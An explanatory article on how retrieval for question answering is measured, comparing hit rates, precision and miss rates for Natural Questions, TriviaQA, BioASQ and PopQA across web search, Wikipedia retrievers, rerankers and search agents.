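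The ceiling on precision matters most when comparing datasets. Two retrievers that search the same corpus for the same questions with the same k have the same ceiling, so any difference in their precision comes from how many matches they found. Natural Questions and TriviaQA may have different ceilings, which may explain some of DPR's 13-point gap in precision between them. Precision at a fixed k also "does not average well", according to the textbook, because it depends strongly on the number of relevant documents, which varies from query to query.

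R-precision avoids this by setting k for each question to R_q, the number of passages that contain the answer, so a perfect retriever always scores 100%. If 8 passages contain the answer and 6 of them are in the retriever's first 8 results, the R-precision is 75%. The drawback is that R_q has to be known. A program could count the matches in a fixed copy of Wikipedia by searching every passage for the accepted answers, but nobody can make that count for a live web search.

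Saggion and colleagues used human judgments to estimate the ceiling on mean precision for their TREC questions. Assessors had found an average of 3.68 texts per question that supported the answer. If only those texts count, mean precision can be at most 18.4% with k = 20 and 1.8% with k = 200. By this stricter standard, Okapi found 1.08 supporting texts per question among its first 20, a precision of 5.4%. Those 1.08 texts are 29% of the supporting texts the assessors had found. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because the assessors are unlikely to have found every supporting text.

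The highest possible precision is usually much higher under the string check than under human judgment, because the string check also counts false matches. The accepted answer for Zijah Sokolović's birthplace, "Sarajevo", must appear in thousands of Wikipedia passages. A retriever that returned ten passages on the city's history would have a precision of 100%, even if none of them mentioned Sokolović. It would score 20% if it instead returned the only two passages stating his birthplace and eight others about him that don't name the city.

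### Different names for the same measure

Researchers have used many names for these quantities, and "recall" is the most confusing. In information retrieval generally, recall is the share of all relevant passages that the retriever found:

recall(q) = relevant passages retrieved for q / relevant passages in the corpus for q

A question can count as a hit even when recall is low. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for texts on Indian knowledge systems, includes the question "What is Jatharagni?" BM25 ranked a relevant passage first, so the question is a hit with a reciprocal rank of 1. But the corpus has 21 relevant passages, and BM25's 20 results included only that one, for a recall of 4.8%. The number of results also limits recall. Another question in the benchmark has 2,549 relevant passages, so 20 results can contain at most 0.8% of them.

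In papers on open-domain question answering, "recall@k" usually means the hit rate. Yang and colleagues define recall as the fraction of questions whose answer appears in at least one retrieved segment. They distinguish this from the recall used in F1, a score that compares the words of a system's answer with those of the accepted answer. "Recall" had three meanings in their field, and they used two of them in the same table.

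Hit rate and recall are equal when each question has exactly one relevant passage, because finding that passage means finding every relevant one. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (Macmillan-Scott, Goworek and Özyiğit, 2025) reports only recall for a dataset of this kind because the hit rate would be identical. Its other dataset has 100 relevant documents per query. For that dataset, the original queries had a hit rate of 69% with 10 results but a recall of only 10% with 50 results.

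The string check allows for more than one good passage, so calling its hit rate "recall" is misleading. *LongRAG* (2024) avoids this problem by using "answer recall" for the presence of the answer string and "recall" for finding the documents that annotators marked as evidence. The table lists the names most likely to cause confusion.

| Quantity | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Share of questions with at least one match | Hit rate, top-k accuracy, recall@k, answer recall, coverage, success |
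| Share of retrieved passages that match | Retrieval precision, precision@k, P@k |
| Mean number of matching passages per question | Answer redundancy |
| Share of all relevant passages that the retriever found | Recall@k |

Some papers also describe the hit rate as if it were precision. Karpukhin and colleagues correctly define top-k accuracy in their text as a fraction of questions. But in the caption to their main retrieval results, they describe it as the percentage of the top 20 or 100 retrieved passages that contain the answer, and in their introduction they write that higher "retrieval precision" leads to more correct answers. On Natural Questions, DPR scores 78.4% with 20 passages and 85.4% with 100. These figures are hit rates. If they were precision, about 85 of every 100 retrieved passages would contain the answer, and passages further down the ranking would match more often than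 those at the top. The 2021 measurement of 16.5% precision for a DPR model trained on the same dataset rules that out.

Mao, Dong and colleagues (2024) repeat the caption's wording in *FIT-RAG*, where they define recall@k as the percentage of the top k documents that contain the answer. They say that they follow earlier papers, including the one on DPR. If they computed the same measure as those papers, their results are hit rates and show only that most questions had at least one retrieved document containing the answer. A reader who took the definition literally would instead conclude that most of the retrieved documents contained it.

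## What a web search returned for the four datasets

Most published hit rates for short factual questions come from searches of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues instead measured retrieval precision on live Google results, which are closer to what a system with web access would read. They collected ten passages for each of about 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ and PopQA. Roughly 70% of the passages did not contain an accepted answer. Many questions had several passages that did, but about three in ten had none.

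### How the researchers collected the passages

The procedure for each question had four steps:

1. Send the question to Google Search without rewording it, and take the top 30 results.
2. Go down the list and keep the first 10 websites that a program can open.
3. On each page, find the paragraph that corresponds to the snippet, the short extract that Google shows under a result's title. Keep that paragraph as the passage and discard the rest of the page.
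4. Run the string check on the 10 passages and calculate the question's retrieval precision.

The researchers describe the string check as a rough measure of retrieval quality. They rely on it because they assume these datasets list most of the ways to write each answer. That assumption is less reliable for Natural Questions, which has short answer lists, than for TriviaQA.

Two worked examples in the paper illustrate what the ten passages look like. In each, a language model sorted the ten retrieved passages, and one it had written from memory, into groups. One question was "Who plays David in Alvin and the Chipmunks?" Four of the retrieved passages named Jason Lee, the correct answer, and five were irrelevant. The tenth was about Zachary Levi, who plays a different character, Toby Seville. The model's own passage had also named Levi, so the retrieved passage about him could mislead a generator.

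The other question was "Who won the Oscar for best actor when Titanic was nominated?" Only one retrieved passage gave the answer, Jack Nicholson. Others covered Walt Disney's record number of Oscars, the 14 nominations for *Titanic*, and Leonardo DiCaprio not being nominated. These passages all share words with the question, so a search engine could easily rank them highly.

Wang and colleagues did not choose questions according to what the search returned. They contrast this with earlier benchmarks that used artificial retrieval errors or were built in ways that accidentally made failures rarer, and they cite CRAG in this context. For *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected up to 50 web pages from the Brave search engine for each of 4,409 questions. They estimated that the pages contained the necessary facts for 93% of the questions that annotators had built from web search results,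 and for 74% of those generated from databases with templates. The gap fits the criticism, since a search can find the answer to a question built from search results. But the database questions also covered many obscure subjects, and the CRAG researchers had noticed that web searches do worse on those.

### Miss rates for the four datasets

The October 2024 version of the paper gives a miss rate for each dataset. The number of questions and the last two columns in the table come from a calculation explained below.

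| Dataset | Questions | Miss rate | 95% range | Questions with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 295 | 34% | 29–39% | About 100 |
| TriviaQA | 283 | 18% | 14–22% | About 51 |
| BioASQ | 286 | 24% | 19–29% | About 69 |
| PopQA | 178 | 50% | 43–57% | 89 |

The ranges use the standard formula for a proportion, where p is the miss rate and n is the number of questions:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

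This gives a margin of about 7 percentage points for PopQA and about 5 for each of the others. The margins cover chance variation in which questions the researchers sampled, assuming they sampled at random, but not mistakes in the string check or changes in Google's results from month to month.

PopQA clearly has the highest miss rate, 16 points above Natural Questions, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Natural Questions probably has a higher miss rate than BioASQ, by 10 points with a margin of about 7. The 6-point gap between BioASQ and TriviaQA could easily be chance.

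PopQA did worst, which isn't surprising given its obscure subjects and bare template questions. BioASQ did better than its difficult vocabulary might suggest, probably because its experts kept only questions with clear support in the literature.

TriviaQA's long alias lists and detailed questions both make a match more likely. Its questions also came from trivia websites, so a search for a question's exact wording may return a quiz page that prints the answer beside it. Such a page is a good source for a generator, but it makes retrieval look easier than it would be for a new question on the same subject.

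The result for Natural Questions is harder to explain, because Google had found a page with the answer for practically all of these questions when Kwiatkowski and colleagues built the dataset. It seems unlikely that a third of the answers had disappeared from the results by 2024, even though Google's rankings had changed and some answers had probably gone out of date. In many of the failures, Google may well have returned a page with the answer, but the snippet came from another part of the page. In others, the passage may have given the answer in words that weren't on the short list of accepted strings.

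### The overall miss rate

Wang and colleagues put the overall miss rate at about 20%, which doesn't fit their own figures for the four datasets. Three of the four rates are above 20%, and the fourth, for TriviaQA, is only slightly below it. Even if all the other questions came from BioASQ, which has the next lowest miss rate, TriviaQA would need to supply two-thirds of the total to bring the average down to 20%.

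The number of questions from each dataset can be worked out from the paper's accuracy tables, which give the percentage of correct final answers to two decimal places. Each percentage must come from a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In the PopQA column, the closest two scores differ by 0.56 points, which is one question out of 178. The other PopQA scores also fit a total of 178, including 29.78% (53 correct) and 35.96% (64 correct). The same method gives 295 questions for Natural Questions, 283 for TriviaQA and 286 for BioASQ.

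Multiples of these numbers would fit the percentages equally well, but the four counts add up to 1,042, the total that Wang and colleagues state in the appendix of the 2025 version. The counts also reproduce the overall accuracies. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 139, 232, 144 and 53 questions correctly without retrieval. That is 568 out of 1,042, or 54.51%, the overall figure in the table. The same counts fit Wang and colleagues' separate table for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

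The overall miss rate is then the average of the four rates, weighted by the number of questions:

(295 × 34% + 283 × 18% + 286 × 24% + 178 × 50%) / 1,042 ≈ 29.6%

The four published percentages are rounded, but they are consistent only with a total of 306 to 312 questions without a match, or 29.4% to 29.9% of all questions. This uncertainty from rounding is small compared with the sampling margin of just under 3 percentage points.

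A miss rate of 20% would mean about 208 questions with no match. Natural Questions and PopQA account for about 189 of these, which would leave 19 for TriviaQA and BioASQ together, but their own rates imply about 120. Either the overall figure or at least one of the dataset figures is therefore wrong. An error in the overall figure seems more likely, and 30% is the better estimate unless the researchers publish a correction. When Wang and colleagues presented the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2025, they left the miss rates out of the text.

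### How the matches were spread across questions

Wang and colleagues plot the distribution of retrieval precision across the questions in each dataset. They say that the distributions differ but that low precision is common in all of them. In the text, they give numbers only for questions with zero precision.

The published averages do limit what the rest of the distribution can look like. Dividing the mean precision of about 30% by the hit rate of about 70% gives the average for questions with at least one match:

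mean precision among the hits ≈ 30% / 70% ≈ 43%

Questions with any match therefore had about four matching passages out of ten on average, as in the example about Alvin and the Chipmunks. This average would still be close to four if the overall miss rate were really 20%. By similar arithmetic, at most about a quarter of the questions could have had matches in all ten passages, and at least two in five must have had matches in fewer than five.

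The number of questions with no match is far higher than chance would produce. Suppose every passage had a 30% chance of matching, whatever happened with the other passages for the same question. The share of questions with no match in ten passages would be

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. That is 29 of the 1,042 questions, compared with about 309 in the data. Under the same assumption, about 96% of questions would have between one and six matches, so nearly every question would have something for the generator to use.

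Part of this clustering could come from mixing easy datasets with hard ones, but that can't explain most of it. If passages matched independently within each dataset, with the same chance p for every passage, a miss rate M would imply

p = 1 − M^(1/10)

This is about 10% for Natural Questions, 16% for TriviaQA, 13% for BioASQ and 7% for PopQA. Across all the questions, only about 12% of passages would match, well below the observed 30%. Questions within the same dataset must therefore differ a great deal in how likely their passages are to match.

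A simple model with two groups comes much closer. Suppose that 30% of the questions have no chance of a match, and that each passage for the remaining questions has a 43% chance. Only about 0.4% of those remaining questions would then end up without a match by chance. The real split is surely less clear-cut, but the model shows that nearly all the misses could come from questions for which this kind of search hardly ever works.

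The passages for one question might fail together for several reasons. The search engine may return results for the wrong reading of the question, as can happen with the two Michael Shelleys. The dataset may accept only an unusual form of the answer, so every passage with the common form fails. Websites also copy from each other and from Wikipedia, so ten pages may be fewer than ten independent sources. Copying can also make passages succeed together, since one copied sentence that contains the answer can produce several matches.

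Clustering also makes the 70% figure less precise. If the 10,420 passages were independent, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point. But passages for the same question tend to be alike in whether they contain the answer, so the margin may be as large as 3 points, which is still small compared with the imprecision of "roughly 70%".

### Keeping one paragraph per page

The benchmark counts a page as containing the answer only if the answer is in the paragraph around the page's snippet. Google chooses snippets to help people decide whether to open a page, and often takes them from where the query's words appear. For the question about the Oscars, the snippet could be a sentence about the nominations for *Titanic*. The page might list that year's winners further down, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

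In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference this makes. They searched Bing for 1,000 questions from AmbigNQ, a version of Natural Questions in which Min and colleagues split ambiguous questions into more specific ones. In one setting, they joined the snippets from the results page. In the other, they opened the pages, extracted all the text, and used BM25 to keep the parts most relevant to the query. They also tried two ways of rewording the question before the search. The table shows their hit rates converted to miss rates.

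| Text kept | Original question | Reworded by ChatGPT | Reworded by a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's snippets | 38.9% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Parts chosen from full pages | 23.6% | 22.5% | 17.8% |

With the original questions, using the full pages reduced the miss rate from 38.9% to 23.6%, a drop of about two-fifths. The same proportional drop would lower the 34% for Natural Questions to about 21%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because Wang and colleagues kept the whole paragraph around each snippet, which already recovered some of the missing text.

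Longer text is also more likely to contain the answer string by accident, which could exaggerate the benefit of full pages. The CRAG results don't depend on string matching alone. Yang and colleagues first checked whether the search results included the page the answer came from. If they didn't, the team used the language model Llama 3 70B to judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. By this test, full pages increased the share of questions with the necessary facts by about 20% compared with snippets. A language model can also make mistakes, but it is less likely to accept an irrelevant page because of a stray number or surname. Both studies found that a good part of the information is on the page but outside the snippet.

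An earlier experiment used the same Google search service as Wang and colleagues and had a much lower miss rate on Natural Questions. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022), Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues opened the top 20 results for each question and split the full text into six-sentence paragraphs. They ranked the paragraphs by TF-IDF, which scores the words a paragraph shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. The top 50 paragraphs contained the answer for 85.0% of the questions, a miss rate of 15%.

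That is less than half of 34%, but the two figures come from setups that differ in several ways. The string has five times as many chances to appear in 50 paragraphs as in 10. One question in the dataset is how many episodes the second season of *Breaking Bad* had, and a small number like that could easily turn up somewhere in 50 paragraphs about television. The ranking step also had far more text to choose from, because the average page had 2,056 words. The results don't show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

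Keeping one paragraph per page affects precision as well as the miss rate. If an article on *Alvin and the Chipmunks* mentions Jason Lee in five paragraphs, it can contribute only one match, and the other nine passages have to come from other websites. A system that could take several paragraphs from the best page would often have higher precision, but not necessarily a lower miss rate, because a page about the wrong person would also fill several places. This affects comparisons between this benchmark and a search of Wikipedia passages, since most Wikipedia retrievers can return several passages from one article.

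The rule about accessible websites probably has a smaller effect. When a site blocks automated visitors, the program replaces it with a lower-ranked Google result, which is less likely on average to answer the question. The program takes 30 results to get 10 usable ones, so it can make many such replacements. A person searching by hand could still open many of the sites it skips.

### Searching with the question as written

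Wang and colleagues sent each question to Google unchanged. They argue that rewording was unnecessary because commercial search engines already improve queries internally. Lazaridou and colleagues also used the exact question because, they note, search engines typically expand queries, for example by adding related terms.

The results from Ma and colleagues partly support this. When they asked ChatGPT to write the search queries, the miss rate fell by only 2.4 points with snippets and 1.1 with full pages. A smaller language model trained to write queries reduced it by 12.3 points with snippets and 5.8 with full pages. But part of that model's training reward depended on whether the retrieved text contained the accepted answer, which is the measure in the table, so the benefit for a reader may be smaller than the drop suggests.

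One of their examples shows how much a small change in wording can affect search results. The question was "What 2000 movie does the song 'All Star' appear in?" Bing's results did not contain the answer for either the original wording or ChatGPT's query, *movie "All Star" 2000*, but they did for the trained model's query, *2000 movie "All Star" song*. The researchers think Bing misinterpreted the number 2000 in ChatGPT's query.

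Rewording should matter more when a question needs several facts. On HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, Lazaridou and colleagues found the answer among the top 50 paragraphs for 55.5% of questions, compared with 85.0% for Natural Questions. They suggest splitting complex questions into simpler searches. Most questions in the four datasets that Wang and colleagues used need only one fact, so rewording should help less there, although it might help with some of the longer TriviaQA questions.

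The evidence for PopQA, the dataset with the most room for improvement, is only indirect. Ma and colleagues report that rewording by ChatGPT raised the share of exactly correct answers from 43.2% to 46.0%. They did not publish a hit rate for this dataset, and the model could choose not to search, so better retrieval may not explain the whole gain.

The choice of text probably inflated the miss rates more than the choice of query did. The 30% miss rate is for a simple system that reads one paragraph from each of ten results. A web search system that reads whole pages should find the answer for noticeably more than 70% of questions like these.

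### Repeating the measurement

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat this search in the same way. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation, the service that Wang and colleagues used no longer accepts new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027. Google's announcement of the change, *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, recommends a replacement that searches up to 50 chosen domains. Customers who need to search the whole web have to contact Google about a separate product.

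Repeating the measurement could give different results even with the same search service. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a search engine's methods change over time and that newly published pages may answer a question more directly. Some of those pages could be copies of the test datasets, which list each question with its accepted answers. Such copies would lower the measured miss rate on these four datasets without making the search better at answering new questions.

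## How the miss rate depends on corpus, retriever and number of passages

Using a fixed copy of Wikipedia avoids changing search results. Many researchers use the December 2018 copy that Karpukhin and colleagues prepared, so new retrievers can search the same text as old ones. When dense retrievers return five passages per question, none of the five contains the answer for roughly a quarter to a third of the questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The miss rate is much higher with keyword search and noticeably lower with 20 passages.

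### Miss rates on Wikipedia

Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, wanted to know whether language models notice when their passages lack the answer, so they first had to find the questions where this happens. They retrieved five passages per question with ColBERTv2. This dense retriever stores a vector for every token in a passage, whereas DPR stores one vector for the whole passage. If the question's tokens have vectors u_1, …, u_n and the passage's tokens have vectors v_1, …, v_m, the score is

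score(q, p) = max_j (u_1 · v_j) + … + max_j (u_n · v_j)

Each term is the similarity between one question token and the passage token closest to it. A passage can therefore score well because a few of its words closely match the question, even if the rest is about something else.

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports hit rates for both 5 and 20 passages. This team, which is not the one that ran the Google searches, used DPR for Natural Questions and Contriever for TriviaQA and PopQA. Their system, WinnowRAG, discards misleading passages after retrieval, so it doesn't affect these hit rates.

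The table shows the published hit rates converted to miss rates. It also includes a single-passage result from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2020 results from Karpukhin and colleagues, and, for contrast, the full-page web search by Lazaridou and colleagues.

| Corpus | Retriever | k | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 20 | 40.9% | 33.1% | – | Karpukhin and colleagues |
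| Wikipedia | BM25 | 100 | 26.3% | 23.3% | – | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | DPR | 20 | 21.6% | 20.6% | – | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | DPR | 100 | 14.6% | 15.0% | – | Karpukhin and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | Contriever | 1 | – | – | 58% (all questions) | *When Not to Trust Language Models* |
| Wikipedia | ColBERTv2 | 5 | 32% | 24% | 33% (all questions) | Park and Lee |
| Wikipedia | DPR or Contriever | 5 | 31.2% | 26.5% | 31.3% (1,399 questions) | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
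| Wikipedia | DPR or Contriever | 20 | 19.9% | 17.3% | 21.8% (1,399 questions) | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
| Full web pages from Google | TF-IDF | 50 | 15% | – | – | Lazaridou and colleagues |

The Wikipedia rows use the standard test sets of 3,610 questions for Natural Questions and 11,313 for TriviaQA, which give a margin of error of at most about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between 32% and 31.2% on Natural Questions is within that margin, but ColBERTv2's 2.5-point lead over Contriever on TriviaQA is probably real.

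Retrieving 20 passages instead of 5 removes about a third of the misses (36% on Natural Questions, 35% on TriviaQA and 30% on PopQA). Going from 20 to 100 removes 27–36% of those that remain, depending on the retriever and dataset. As a rule of thumb, each doubling of the number of passages removes 13–20% of the remaining misses. Some of this gain comes from passages that contain the answer string by chance.

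The choice of retriever can matter more than a large change in the number of passages. On Natural Questions, BM25 with 100 passages misses more questions than DPR with 20.

### From keyword search to dense retrieval

The largest improvement came in 2020, with DPR. With five passages, its hit rate on Natural Questions was 65.2%, compared with 42.9% for BM25. With 20 passages, DPR's gain over BM25 was 19 percentage points on Natural Questions and 12.5 on TriviaQA. The extra clues in trivia questions may help BM25, which would explain the smaller gain on TriviaQA.

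Karpukhin and colleagues found that training DPR on 1,000 questions was enough for it to beat BM25 on the Natural Questions development set. Training on all of the roughly 59,000 available questions improved the results further.

Combining BM25 and DPR lowered the hit rate with 20 passages on Natural Questions from 78.4% to 76.6% and raised it on TriviaQA from 79.4% to 79.8%. The combined method merged the top 2,000 passages from each retriever and ranked them by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the DPR score. It was of little use on these two datasets but helped on some others.

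"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" found that its dense retriever, DPR, did worse than BM25 on only one dataset, SQuAD, where the hit rates with 20 passages were 63.2% for DPR and 68.8% for BM25. The paper suggests two reasons. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at the paragraph that answers it, so the question and paragraph share many words, which favors BM25. The questions also come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, so DPR had a narrow set of training examples. A retriever that does better on one set of questions may therefore do worse on another, even with the same corpus.

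### Which questions the test includes

Two miss rates for "TriviaQA" may come from different sets of questions. *LURE-RAG* (2026), a study of a lightweight method for reordering search results, describes a filtered version that keeps a question only if an accepted answer appears somewhere in the passage collection. This removes every question that is certain to be a miss. Suppose a retriever misses 24% of all questions, and for 5% of all questions the corpus has no matching passage. After filtering, the miss rate would be

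(24 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 20%

Excluding questions whose answers are not in the corpus lowers the miss rate without improving the retriever. This filtering makes sense for comparing two retrievers, since neither can find a missing answer. But users would still ask the excluded questions, so the unfiltered rate better describes how often the system fails.

The PopQA results also come from different sets of questions. Park and Lee tested all 14,267 questions, while Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 1,399 and set aside the other 12,868 as training data. They don't explain how they chose the 1,399, but these are probably the same questions that the developers of Self-RAG, an earlier system, used to test it. That set also has 1,399 PopQA questions, all about rare subjects (fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month), and Wang, Chen and colleagues follow Self-RAG's retrieval procedure.

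If so, the results give no sign that answers to questions about rare subjects are much harder to find in Wikipedia. Contriever missed 31.3% of these questions with five passages, while ColBERTv2 missed 33% of the full dataset. The retrievers differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

### Why PopQA did worse on the web

In the Google study, Wang and colleagues found no match for the answer to half of their 178 PopQA questions, even with ten passages per question. ColBERTv2 missed only a third with five passages from Wikipedia. Chance is unlikely to explain this 17-point gap, because if the true miss rate on the web were 33%, a random sample of 178 questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.

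Web search's miss rate was about the same as ColBERTv2's on Natural Questions and 6 points lower on TriviaQA, the other two datasets with figures for both. A good explanation of the PopQA result therefore has to involve something that affects that dataset more than the others. There are several candidates, but the evidence for most of them is indirect.

The 178 questions may be harder than PopQA as a whole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29.8% of them correctly without retrieved passages, while GPT-3, a much older and weaker model, answered 35% of the full dataset correctly in the original study. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, got 28.9% on the 1,399 questions that are probably about rare subjects. These results suggest that the 178 questions also lean towards rare subjects, although Claude may have scored lower partly because it declined to guess.

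Harder questions alone don't explain the gap, because Contriever did well on the same 1,399 questions when searching Wikipedia. Its miss rates for 5 and 20 passages imply a rate of about 26% for ten, roughly half the web figure. Rarity could explain the gap only if it hurt web search more than Wikipedia search. CRAG supports this explanation, since it found that web searches do worse on obscure subjects, but it used different questions and a different search engine.

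PopQA's link to Wikipedia is probably a large part of the explanation, but no experiment here isolates its effect. Every subject in PopQA has a Wikipedia article, because the dataset's creators measured fame by Wikipedia page views. Each passage in the Wikipedia corpus begins with its article's title, so even a passage that refers to the subject only as "he" includes the subject's name. Five passages can also cover an entire 500-word article, whereas the Google study kept only one paragraph per page. For a little-known subject, there may be few good pages besides the Wikipedia article.

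**Snippet selection.** The paragraph around Google's snippet may not be the one with the answer. Ma and colleagues tested this effect only with Bing and a version of Natural Questions. If full pages removed the same two-fifths of the misses on PopQA, the web miss rate would fall to about 30%, close to the Wikipedia figures. However, web search did about as well as ColBERTv2 on Natural Questions, where snippets also affected the results, so snippets would have to cause more misses on PopQA to explain the gap there.

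*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) extracted facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and found that 65% of PopQA questions were about facts not among them. If Google often takes its snippet from the opening of an article, it will miss many of these answers. The 65% probably overestimates the missing facts, because the extraction relied on links between articles and so ignored anything mentioned only in plain text.

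Shared names are a plausible but untested cause of the gap. A Wikipedia search for Michael Shelley can return the wrong man, and the web has many more people with that name. PopQA's template questions give little detail to tell them apart.

Researchers could test these explanations by running the same PopQA questions through three searches: Wikipedia passages, one paragraph from each web page, and full web pages. If full pages eliminated most of the gap, the main problem would be using only one paragraph per page. If not, researchers could then check whether the remaining misses were about people with common names.

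### Famous subjects and obscure facts

More text mentions famous subjects, which can make retrieval easier, but the retriever also has to choose among more mentions. Maekawa and colleagues separated the fame of a subject from the fame of the fact in question. They built a dataset of 14,837 questions from facts stated in Wikipedia. For each question, they counted how often the subject appeared in their extracted facts and how often it appeared with the question's relation, such as "educated at". They then split the questions at the medians, 12 for subjects and 5 for subject–relation pairs.

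Of the four groups of questions, BM25 did worst on those about rarely mentioned facts about often mentioned subjects, where its top passage contained the answer less than 60% of the time. For example, for a question about where George H. W. Bush was educated, the answer is Yale, but BM25 returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University. The passage looks like a good match because it contains Bush's name and mentions a university. By contrast, for a question about where the little-known novelist Ellen Litman studied, BM25 returned a short biography that names the University of Pittsburgh. Wikipedia has far fewer passages about Litman that could be retrieved instead.

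These results apply only to obscure facts that the corpus contains. Every fact in this dataset came from Wikipedia, so the corpus always had a passage with the answer. In ordinary use, the least-known facts are also the most likely to be missing from the corpus, so obscurity can still raise the miss rate.

Rare names also affect which type of retriever works best. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that language models gave more correct answers on PopQA as a whole with passages from Contriever than with passages from BM25, but that BM25 was better for the least popular subjects. The paper compared final answers, not hit rates, but better retrieval is the most natural explanation.

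The way BM25 weights words helps to explain its advantage. In a common version of the formula, a word that appears in n of the N passages has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

With 21 million passages, a surname that appears in only three has a weight of about 15.6, while a word that appears in a million has a weight of about 3.0. The few passages that contain the surname therefore usually rank highest. A dense retriever doesn't explicitly weight words by rarity. The name may not have appeared in its training data, and the retriever can place it close to similar names, as Contriever did when it returned Ali Sokol for a question about Zijah Sokolović.

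This advantage disappears when the name is common or the question describes the subject without naming it. It also doesn't help the retriever pick the right passage about Bush, because all the competing passages contain the name.

### BioASQ and PubMed

Searches of PubMed for BioASQ questions usually produce a different kind of score. Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *RAGGED*, tested BM25 and ColBERT on 3,837 BioASQ questions. Their corpus had 58 million passages, each of them the title or the abstract of a biomedical article. They measured the share of the gold passages, those that the BioASQ experts had marked as evidence, that each retriever found:

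| Retriever | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 8.8% | 19.6% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| ColBERT | 8.8% | 20.7% | 27.1% | 34.3% | 38.6% |

These figures are recall, the share of a question's gold passages that the retriever finds, so subtracting them from 100% does not give a miss rate. For a question with ten gold passages, about the average for BioASQ, a retriever that finds one of them has a recall of 10%, and recall with k = 5 can't exceed 50%.

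The gold list also leaves out relevant abstracts that the experts didn't select, so a retriever gets no credit for finding one, even if the abstract states the answer. A string check also can't suit all 3,837 questions. Even the larger 2026 dataset has only 2,967 factoid and list questions, so some of the 3,837 must be of other types.

Results on Natural Questions suggest how much the choice of measure affects the reported rate. Hsia and colleagues also tested ColBERT on that dataset, and it retrieved 25.7% of the gold passages with k = 5. Park and Lee used a retriever of the same family and found an answer string in the top five passages for 68% of the questions. The two teams used different versions of Wikipedia and different subsets of the questions, but these differences are unlikely to account for most of the 42-point gap.

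Dense retrieval had little advantage over BM25 on the biomedical text in PubMed. ColBERT beat BM25 by about one point on BioASQ with k = 5, compared with nearly 18 points on Natural Questions. Biomedical questions often contain the exact name of a gene or drug, which BM25 can match directly. ColBERT may also have handled this vocabulary poorly because it was trained on general web text.

More recently, Bal and Puhan (2026) reported much higher scores on a different measure in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They retrieved ten chunks of text for each of 250 BioASQ questions and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the results. A simple dense search scored 0.81 for contextual precision, which they describe as the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant. Adding BM25 raised the score only to 0.82, and reordering the results with a second model raised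 it to 0.85. Searching with several rewordings of the question lowered it to 0.67.

These scores are not string-match rates either, since a chunk can be relevant without containing the answer. The search was also far easier, because the corpus had only 40,181 passages, less than a thousandth of the number that Hsia and colleagues searched, and included every passage the questions needed.

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) uses a setup better suited to a string check. It keeps only the factoid questions from BioASQ and searches PubMed with BGE-large, a newer embedding model (one that turns text into vectors for dense retrieval). Counting the questions with an answer match in that setup would give a figure comparable with those for the other datasets. Until someone publishes that figure, the 24% miss rate from Google is probably the best guide to BioASQ, though it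 is for the web rather than PubMed.

### Newer retrievers and search agents

One way to improve an existing search is to add a reranker. The first retriever collects a pool of perhaps 100 passages, and a second, slower model reorders them so that the best ones come first. The reranker usually reads the question and the passage together, so it can notice details that are lost when each becomes a separate vector. But it can only reorder the pool. If the pool has no matching passage, the question remains a miss:

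miss rate after reranking ≥ miss rate of the whole pool

In the 2020 figures, DPR missed 21.6% of Natural Questions with 20 passages and 14.6% with 100. A perfect reranker working on those 100 passages could therefore lower the miss rate at k = 20 by 7 points, to 14.6%. With 100 passages from BM25, it could lower the rate by almost 15 points, but only to 26.3%, which is still higher than DPR's 21.6% without a reranker.

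The size of the pool therefore affects comparisons between rerankers. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) tests many rerankers on Natural Questions with pools of 100 documents. It reports that some of its results differ from those in the original papers, which used pools of 1,000.

A search agent changes the pool itself. The language model reads the first results and writes a new query if it judges them inadequate. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these agents. One, Search-o1, relies on instructions in its prompt and condenses the retrieved text before it continues reasoning. Another, Search-R1, learned when to search and what to search for through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Each search returned five results.

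| Agent | Text it searched | Searches per PopQA question | Retrieval recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1 | Wikipedia passages | 1.53 | 76.3% |
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia passages | 1.36 | 77.2% |
| Search-o1 | Graph of linked facts | 1.52 | 78.1% |
| Graph-R1 | Graph of linked facts | 1.38 | 78.6% |

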